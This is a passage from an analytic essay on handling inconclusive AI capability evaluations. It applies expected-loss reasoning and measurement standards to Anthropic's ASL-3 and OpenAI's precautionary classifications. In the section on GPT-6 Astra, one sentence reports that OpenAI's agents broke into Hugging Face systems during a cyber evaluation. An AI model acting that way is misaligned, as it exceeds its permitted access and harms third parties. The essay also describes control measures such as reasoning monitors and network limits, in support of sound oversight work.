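With d fixed at 0.3, she would also have deferred after 49 to 52 successes. But another 100 runs would then rarely lower the probability enough for her to clear the model, so she should restrict it immediately.

Allowing for shared error can also change the answer. With the shared error of 0.05, another 100 runs after 45 successes were not worth doing. If those runs were the only next step available, she should restrict the model rather than call the result inconclusive.

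### Inconclusive results in measurement standards

The international standard ISO 10576 allows an inconclusive result. The current edition, ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), recommends testing in two stages. In the first, the laboratory measures the item and calculates an uncertainty interval. If the whole interval is on the permitted side of the limit, the item conforms, and if the whole interval is on the other side, it does not. If the interval includes the limit, the laboratory measures again, combines the two results and recalculates the interval. If the new interval still includes the limit, the result is inconclusive.

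In the running example with 95% intervals, the first stage would clear a model with 40 or fewer successes and restrict one with 60 or more. A model with 45 successes would go to the second stage. If that stage is another 100 runs, the evaluator can clear the model only if at most 41 succeed. On her current evidence, there is about a 70% chance that the second stage will also be inconclusive.

Many results stay inconclusive because the procedure does not account for the losses from errors and delay. In terms of Chow's rule, a two-sided 95% interval defers when p is between 0.025 and 0.975. This is the best policy if the two errors are equally bad and deferring is only a fortieth as bad as either. Few developers with a finished model would see waiting as that minor a loss, and an evaluator worried about catastrophe would not consider the errors equally bad.

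The second stage helps an item that conforms by a small margin. In the example, it raises the chance of clearing a model with a true success rate of 0.40 from about 54% to about 85%. However, ISO notes that it also slightly raises the probability of passing items just beyond the limit. For a model exactly at T, the chance of a false clearance rises from about 3% to about 5%, because the model has two opportunities to pass. ISO provides a one-stage version for users who cannot accept the extra risk.

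The two stages can use different methods, so the second could use better prompts or a larger token budget. ISO also recommends checking whether the results of the two stages are consistent. If the evaluator saw 45 successes in the first 100 runs and 65 in the next 100, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error. She should find out what changed before pooling the two batches into a score of 0.55.

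ISO 10576 explicitly excludes rules for acting on an inconclusive result, as did its earlier edition, ISO's *Statistical methods* (2003). The earlier edition also aimed to ensure that later measurements, even more precise ones, would not overturn a pass. The current edition drops this wording and requires only that the risk of error be small. AI evaluators would struggle to meet the older aim, since better prompting or more computing power can reveal abilities that an earlier test missed.

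OIML's guide mentions measuring again as a possible decision, but its methods cover only accepting and rejecting. In one of its examples, though, suspect samples go on to a confirmation procedure. The example concerns nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth in food-producing animals. Some animals produce it naturally, so the limit is 2.00 µg/L instead of zero. A laboratory treats a sample as suspect only if there is at least a 95% probability that it exceeds the limit. The laboratory tests ten prepared samples, finds a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L, and multiplies it by 1.83 (the 95% point for a set this small) to get a guard band of 0.37 µg/L. It adds the guard band to the limit, so a sample is suspect if it measures 2.37 µg/L or more.

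An evaluator could copy the confirmation step, but she should choose carefully where the confirmation zone starts. The laboratory does not follow up a sample that measures 2.20 µg/L, even though the sample has about an 83% chance of being over the limit. That rule makes sense for protecting farmers from unfounded suspicion. An AI developer who applied the same 95% rule to 100 runs would order a confirmation test only for scores above about 0.58. But when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the confirmation zone should start well below the threshold, at about 0.41 in the running example.

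### Delay, retesting and avoidance

One objection to a third outcome is that an inconclusive verdict only delays a decision that somebody must eventually make about the model. While the verdict is open, people either can or cannot use the model, so the developer has in practice already made a choice. This is a good argument against deferring without a plan, but it is weaker when a further test lowers the evaluator's expected loss even after she includes the losses from waiting.

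She also needs a deadline, which she can set using the same calculation. After 45 successes, another 100 runs have a net value of 0.27 before subtracting the loss from waiting. If that loss is 0.03 per week, she should defer only if she expects the results within nine weeks. She should fix the deadline at the start, because extensions are easy to justify one at a time. After nine weeks without results, she can't recover what she lost by waiting, and one more week for a gain of 0.27 seems worthwhile. It would be if the results really were a week away, but if she has already believed this several times, she should doubt her forecast.

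Inconclusive verdicts could also lead to endless retesting, a new form of the optional stopping problem. ISO's procedure prevents this by ending after two stages. An evaluator who weighs expected losses can limit the total number of further runs in advance, for example to 200, which was close to the best batch size in the running example. Once she has used them all, she applies the two-way rule, which has no inconclusive option, and clears the model only if p is at most 0.10.

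The best-supported objection to the third outcome is that an interested party can use it to avoid a bad verdict. Forensic examiners who compare fired bullets may answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive". In one proficiency test, almost half the responses were inconclusive, according to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. A report by the examiners' professional association accepts that such an answer can be inappropriate but does not explain how to tell when it is. Some of the examiners in the test may have been right to answer "inconclusive", but without a criterion nobody can distinguish them from those who were avoiding the risk of a wrong answer.

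A published zone provides this criterion for capability tests, since anyone can check whether the score was inside it. But a developer can still make an inconclusive result more likely by testing too little. With d = 0.3 and 20 runs, the zone covers 6 to 11 successes. A model with a true success rate of 0.60, well above the threshold, lands in that zone about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for 100 runs. The rule should therefore include a minimum number of runs.

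People who compare evaluators' track records must also decide how to count inconclusive verdicts. *Monitoring the quality of SARS‐CoV‐2 virus detection in molecular diagnostic laboratories* describes a quality survey of COVID-19 laboratories that counted an inconclusive result as wrong in its first round and as "not tested" in its second. The published analysis counts inconclusive results as wrong in both rounds. If they are counted as "not tested", a laboratory can improve its apparent accuracy by reporting hard samples as inconclusive.

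*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting indeterminate results as a separate category and counting them as errors when calculating accuracy. An indeterminate scan counts as a missed case if the patient turns out to be ill and as a false alarm if not. In AI evaluation, counting every inconclusive verdict as an error would penalize an evaluator who deferred for good reason and might push her to guess. It seems fairer to report these verdicts separately, with the score and the zone, without counting them as errors. This also works when nobody finds out the model's true success rate, which may be the usual case.

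### The default when time runs out

An inconclusive verdict needs a stated default outcome in case the deadline passes without new evidence. The probability would still be what it was after the first 100 runs, so the evaluator can compare the two possible defaults by expected loss.

| Successes in 100 runs | Probability of being at or above T | Expected loss if the default is to clear | Expected loss if the default is to restrict |
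|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 43 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 45 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.65 | 5.89 | 0.35 |

After 45 successes, the default should be to restrict. Restricting is also the better choice if one default has to cover the whole zone. It adds at most 0.63 to the expected loss, after 41 successes, whereas clearing by default adds more than 5 after 52.

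If the default is to restrict, every developer whose model falls in the inconclusive zone has a reason to finish the further test on time. A default that varied with the score would have a lower calculated expected loss, since it would clear models with 41 to 43 successes. But a developer with such a model could get clearance by letting the deadline pass, without risking the further test.

This result depends on fixed losses. When losses grew with the distance from the threshold, the verdict after 45 successes was to clear the model, and the default for that score would also be to clear it. The developer should therefore publish the default with the cost ratio and the shape of the loss.

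The table also assumes that missing results carry no information, which is doubtful when the developer controls the testing. Suppose that developers complete the further test for 90% of models below the threshold but only 50% of those at or above it, because some abandon a test that is going badly. If no result arrives, the odds that the model is at or above the threshold are multiplied by five, and the probability rises from 0.16 to about 0.49. Clearing the model by default would then have an expected loss of about 4.4, compared with 0.51 for restricting it. These completion rates are invented, but even a much smaller difference would count against clearing a model by default when its developer hasn't delivered the evidence.

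## Provisional safeguards while the verdict is open

After an inconclusive verdict, decision-makers must still choose what to do with the model until further results arrive. Expected loss can guide this choice too.

### Three ways to wait

Suppose the model in the running example is already in use on the developer's own servers. After 45 successes in 100 runs, the probability p that it is at or above the threshold is 0.16. The developer can let people keep using it as before, hold it back until the results arrive, or offer it under provisional safeguards. The table shows invented losses for each week of waiting, where 1 is the loss from one false alarm.

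| Interim action | Loss per week if θ is below T | Loss per week if θ is at or above T | Expected loss per week at p = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model as before | 0 | 0.30 | 0.048 |
| Hold it back | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Use it under provisional safeguards | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The figure of 0.03 matches the weekly loss from waiting assumed earlier. It represents the burden of unnecessary filters if the model is below the threshold, and the harm that gets past the filters if the model is at or above it.

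Provisional safeguards are better than using the model as before when 0.30p is more than 0.03, or p is above 0.10. Leaving them off adds 0.27 to the weekly loss if the model is at or above the threshold and saves 0.03 if it is below. The verdict has the same break-even probability because its losses also have a ratio of 9 to 1. Holding the model back is the best choice only if the safeguards work badly and p is fairly high. After 50 successes (p = 0.50), for example, it would be best only if the filters let through more than 0.17 of harm per week.

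The length of the wait matters because filters and monitoring take work to set up. Suppose setup adds a one-time loss of 0.10. The total expected loss over the wait is as follows, with the best choice in bold.

| First 100 runs | Wait | Use as before | Hold back | Provisional safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 successes | 2 weeks | **0.10** | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 45 successes | 9 weeks | 0.43 | 0.90 | **0.37** |
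| 50 successes | 1 week | 0.15 | **0.10** | 0.13 |
| 50 successes | 9 weeks | 1.35 | 0.90 | **0.37** |

After 45 successes, the safeguards are worth setting up only if the wait will be longer than about five and a half weeks. After 50 successes, the developer should hold the model back for any wait shorter than about a week and a half. A developer that still has suitable safeguards from an earlier model avoids the set-up loss, so it should switch them on at once in all four cases.

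If the model is actually below the threshold, 33 weeks of provisional safeguards cause as much loss as one false alarm. Without a review, the safeguards are an ordinary restriction rather than a provisional one.

### Releases that nobody can take back

These calculations assume that the developer can correct a mistake when the test results arrive. That is roughly true for a model on its own servers, but not for one whose weights it has published.

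If a model is wrongly cleared and its weights are published, the full loss of 9 applies even if a test exposes the mistake a week later. The expected loss of publishing after 45 successes is therefore still 1.44, while continuing hosted use unchanged for another week adds only 0.048.

Suppose the developer withholds the weights during another 100 runs. As calculated earlier, the loss from the runs and the average loss remaining after them total 0.57, and each week of waiting adds 0.10. The total stays below 1.44 for up to 8.7 weeks, but it stays below 0.84, the expected loss from deciding now never to publish the weights, for only 2.7 weeks. The test is therefore worth waiting for only if the results arrive within 2.7 weeks. If people can use the model on the developer's servers under provisional safeguards in the meantime, the weekly loss falls to 0.03 and the limit rises to nine weeks.

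Theft can make the release of a hosted model irreversible too. If weak security gives a thief a 1% chance of success each week, the risk of theft adds as much as 0.09 to the expected weekly loss from continuing to use a dangerous model as before. This is a reason to strengthen security before the verdict, even when the evaluator thinks the filters can wait.

### A result under the limit that did not clear the model

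In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having decided whether the model needed them. The capability threshold for these protections covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and was similar to the company's current threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under the company's policy at the time, ASL-3 applied to any model that had reached the threshold. It also applied if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which amounts to a guard band expressed in words.

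One of the tests shows how the guard band was applied. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only basic internet access scored 25% on average. The group that also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to a factor of 2.8, so both models were under the limit. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, but that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for it.

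Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points around the averages for the control group and Opus 4, and 11 for Sonnet 4. If these are standard deviations across about nine people per group, a flat prior gives a probability of roughly 0.3 that the true factor was above 2.8 for Opus 4, and between 0.01 and 0.03 for Sonnet 4. An evaluator with only this trial and fixed losses would have reached both of Anthropic's verdicts at any loss ratio from about 3 to about 30.

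The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the mark of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested.

For a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic defined something close to a published inconclusive zone. A score under 50% would help to rule out the need for ASL-3, a score over 80% would indicate that the model needed it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle zone, but Anthropic noted only that it remained below the upper threshold. Sonnet 4's other test results may have served as the additional evaluation, but a reader cannot tell how strong those results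 had to be for Anthropic to clear a model in the middle zone.

The ASL-3 measures included filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which makes theft slower and easier to notice. Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate requests and to use a moderate amount of extra computing power.

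Anthropic planned to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might return to the earlier protections if they proved sufficient. It also said a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, which is expected because smaller differences require larger samples to detect. The announcement gives no date for a verdict, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one for this model since.

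Anthropic also acted early because it expected later models to need ASL-3 and wanted practice in running it. That practice makes a false alarm less wasteful. If half the loss from a false alarm in the running example came from building safeguards that the next model would need anyway, the effective ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm would rise from 9 to 18, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.10 to about 0.05.

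### A label carried from one model to the next

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code for its user. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model is rated High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

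It argued that the previous models were already close to the threshold, so several improvements since then could together take a model across, even if each looked minor. The argument is sound because the decision depends on how close a model is to the threshold, not on how much it improves on the last model. An evaluator who only asks whether each model is much better than its predecessor could clear every model in a slowly improving line.

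The test results alone would not have settled whether ChatGPT agent had reached the capability threshold. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, chose ten very difficult literature-search questions that OpenAI's earlier model, o3, usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the questions are equally hard and independent, a model no better than o3 would answer at least four correctly about one time in twenty. On 15 hard virology questions, ChatGPT agent failed as o3 had.

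OpenAI warned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow because they covered only the variation between attempts at the same problems, leaving out some of the error from the choice of problems. It also described its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do. Both points justify a wider margin below the threshold.

The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, points out that the model performed similarly to o3. OpenAI may still have been right to classify the two differently. Suppose the probability of being over the capability threshold was 0.09 for o3 and 0.12 for ChatGPT Agent. If wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it, OpenAI should clear o3 and restrict ChatGPT Agent, even though few tests could tell them apart. Without published probabilities, outsiders cannot tell whether this or a change of policy explains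 the different classifications.

The safeguards included refusals of dangerous requests and a system that flagged others for expert review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model had the dangerous ability but thought releasing it without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". The staff member was making the expected-loss argument without numbers. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, called the classification a significant step and said the approach prioritised safety.

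However, the benefit depends on whether the developer applies the safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent* criticises OpenAI's standard for High security as vague and argues that outsiders have essentially no way to disprove a claim to have met it. In the running example, if the safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the interim loss for a model at or above the threshold would be 0.15 per week instead of 0.03.

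OpenAI had still not settled the question when it released its next model, GPT-5, in August 2025. It again reported no definitive evidence and again chose the precautionary treatment. In February 2026 it was still "treating" a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in biology, "like other recent models".

### Tests that can clear a model but not convict it

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High in this field if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three benchmarks, each with its own "canary threshold". OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for a model to be High, but not sufficient. It can therefore clear a model that fails any of them, and it restricts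 a model that passes all three because that model might be High.

The rule did separate two successive models. For the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI concluded that it did not reach High in cybersecurity, and it later gave insufficient consistency as the reason. The two models' results were:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | About equal | About equal |
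| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (attacks on simulated networks) | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The Cyber Range result suggests a real improvement. The gap on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, is much weaker evidence of one. OpenAI ran 34 of its problems, so a 90% score has a standard error of around 5 percentage points if the problems are treated as a sample from a wider population. If the pass mark was between the two scores, chance could easily have put the models on opposite sides of it.

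Requiring a pass on all three tests also makes a false clearance more likely. If a model that truly is High has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has a 27% chance of failing at least one and being cleared. To keep that chance at 10%, OpenAI would have to set the pass marks low enough for such a model to pass each one about 97% of the time. OpenAI does make one correction in this direction by counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't make the model look less capable than it is.

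GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks from the outside security company Irregular. This is some evidence that the model was below the capability threshold. OpenAI restricted it anyway, which is reasonable when wrongly clearing a model is much worse than wrongly restricting one. But the published account leaves out how much this result lowered the probability that the model had crossed the threshold, and what result would have been low enough to clear it.

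The safeguards trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required identity checks for people who often used its riskier functions. The monitor's false alarms partly show the burden on legitimate users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the model's answers that it flagged were of the kind it was looking for. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous cases. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system sends suspicious traffic to a less capable model, which should affect only a very small portion of requests in ordinary use.

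OpenAI added safeguards when it lacked proof about the cyber threshold, but it was less cautious about long-range autonomy. It interpreted its framework as requiring internal-use safeguards only if a model with High cyber ability could also act on its own for long periods. The company admitted that it had no robust evaluation of this autonomy and relied on substitutes. It then treated the lack of evidence of autonomy as support for not requiring the safeguards.

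The public message was also less careful than the system card. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A reader's comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* shows similar confusion about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had. Today's safeguards are the same in both cases, but in the second, whether the model has reached the threshold is still an open question.

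### A verdict reached in 25 days

OpenAI's next major decision shows how a developer can settle an open verdict. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on a few days of preliminary tests and experts' views.

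OpenAI combined two of the interim actions in the payoff table. It allowed some work on Astra to continue under stricter controls, with isolated test environments, limited network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning. It paused internal work that did not yet meet those controls. Pausing makes sense when safeguards take time to build, because it prevents harm until they are ready. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

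OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. These delays were due partly to Astra's test results, but they also followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

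On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a final verdict of Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

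These tests were much more useful than rerunning the original benchmark would have been, because they addressed the error that leaked answers introduced into every run. They also show why evaluators can sometimes reach a verdict of "at or above" quickly. A few working attacks prove that a model can do something, whereas failed attempts may only mean that it needed better tools or prompts. OpenAI still had to judge whether these examples extended to "many" systems, as its threshold requires.

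OpenAI kept controls in place after the verdict. It restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, and planned to release Astra with its most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Resuming paused work depended on whether the controls were good enough, rather than on whether the model had turned out to be less capable. That is the better condition for a model that is probably above the threshold, because safeguards can make the work acceptable whatever the results of the remaining tests.

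Anthropic also gave a firmer verdict in 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had "likely crossed" CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. "Likely" is not an exact probability, but it suggests one above one half, whereas a developer might be unable to rule out something with a probability of 0.10. In its July verdict on Claude Opus 5 and automated AI research, described earlier, Anthropic came to the opposite conclusion.

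Verdicts on capability thresholds may be becoming less important. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, in which crossing a capability level triggered stricter safeguards. According to *Section 2*, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on assessing overall risk. That could be an improvement if the thresholds are poorly chosen, but it makes the decision rule harder for outsiders to reconstruct.

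### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

When a developer restricts a model because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it must mean that the probability that the model has the capability is above some small value, which the developer has not stated. No test reduces that probability to zero, so a developer that applied the phrase literally would have to restrict every model. Yet developers do rule capabilities out. OpenAI ruled out the High level of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex in the same document that treated the model as High in cybersecurity.

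A "cannot rule out" rule restricts a model unless the probability that it has the dangerous capability is below a set value. If that value is 0.10, the rule is the same as the expected-loss rule with λ = 9, which treats a missed capability as nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is 0.01, the ratio is 99. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a sound reason for restricting a model when a missed capability would do more harm than a false alarm. Waiting for definitive evidence would be a worse mistake, because it would treat the false alarm as the more harmful error.

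None of these developers appears to have published the probability behind a precautionary decision, the cost ratio, a budget for further tests, or an expiry date for the provisional treatment. Anthropic's factor of 2.8, its three zones for virology, and OpenAI's canary thresholds come closest to a usable rule, but they apply to single tests. The companies may have more detailed internal rules.

The missing numbers matter less for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether to test further. Suppose "cannot rule out" means that p is above 0.10 and "no definitive evidence" means that it is below 0.95. In the running example, both phrases are then true after anything from 44 to 58 successes, and restricting the model is the right choice throughout this range. But another 100 runs are worth 0.47 after 44 successes and less than 0.01 after 55, so a reader who knows only the two phrases cannot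 tell whether the developer should keep testing.

### When the phrase stops distinguishing models

Critics can reasonably worry that a precautionary label will never be removed. OpenAI gave the same biological classification to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If a company restricts a model mainly because its predecessor was close to the threshold, that argument will apply at least as well to the next model, whatever the tests show. The label then shows when the company became cautious, but little about any particular model.

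There is no evidence so far that this has happened everywhere. Developers used the same kind of reasoning to distinguish Claude Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex from GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, in cybersecurity before reaching a different conclusion about Astra. A label that covers every new model may also be correct, if all of them are above the threshold.

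Writing about the decision on Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI ask whether existing biological tests measure the risk that matters. If they do not, running them more times would still not allow the developer to rule out that risk. The developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a trial in which novices do practical laboratory work, and provisional safeguards could stay in place until that evidence is available.

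Developers may also have little reason to finish the testing. In the running example, another 100 runs would reduce the expected loss from false alarms by about 0.51, but the developer will ignore much of that benefit if most of it goes to users. A developer that bears a fifth of the loss would gain about 0.10, roughly what the runs cost. It might also prefer an open verdict to a public finding that its model can help people make weapons.

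A short product cycle weakens the incentive further. OpenAI released GPT-5 within weeks of ChatGPT agent, so a verdict on the older model would soon have lost most of its direct value. It could still have been useful, because a developer that knows which side of the threshold one model was on has a better basis for judging the next. Without that knowledge, the developer carries both the uncertainty and the safeguards over to each new model.
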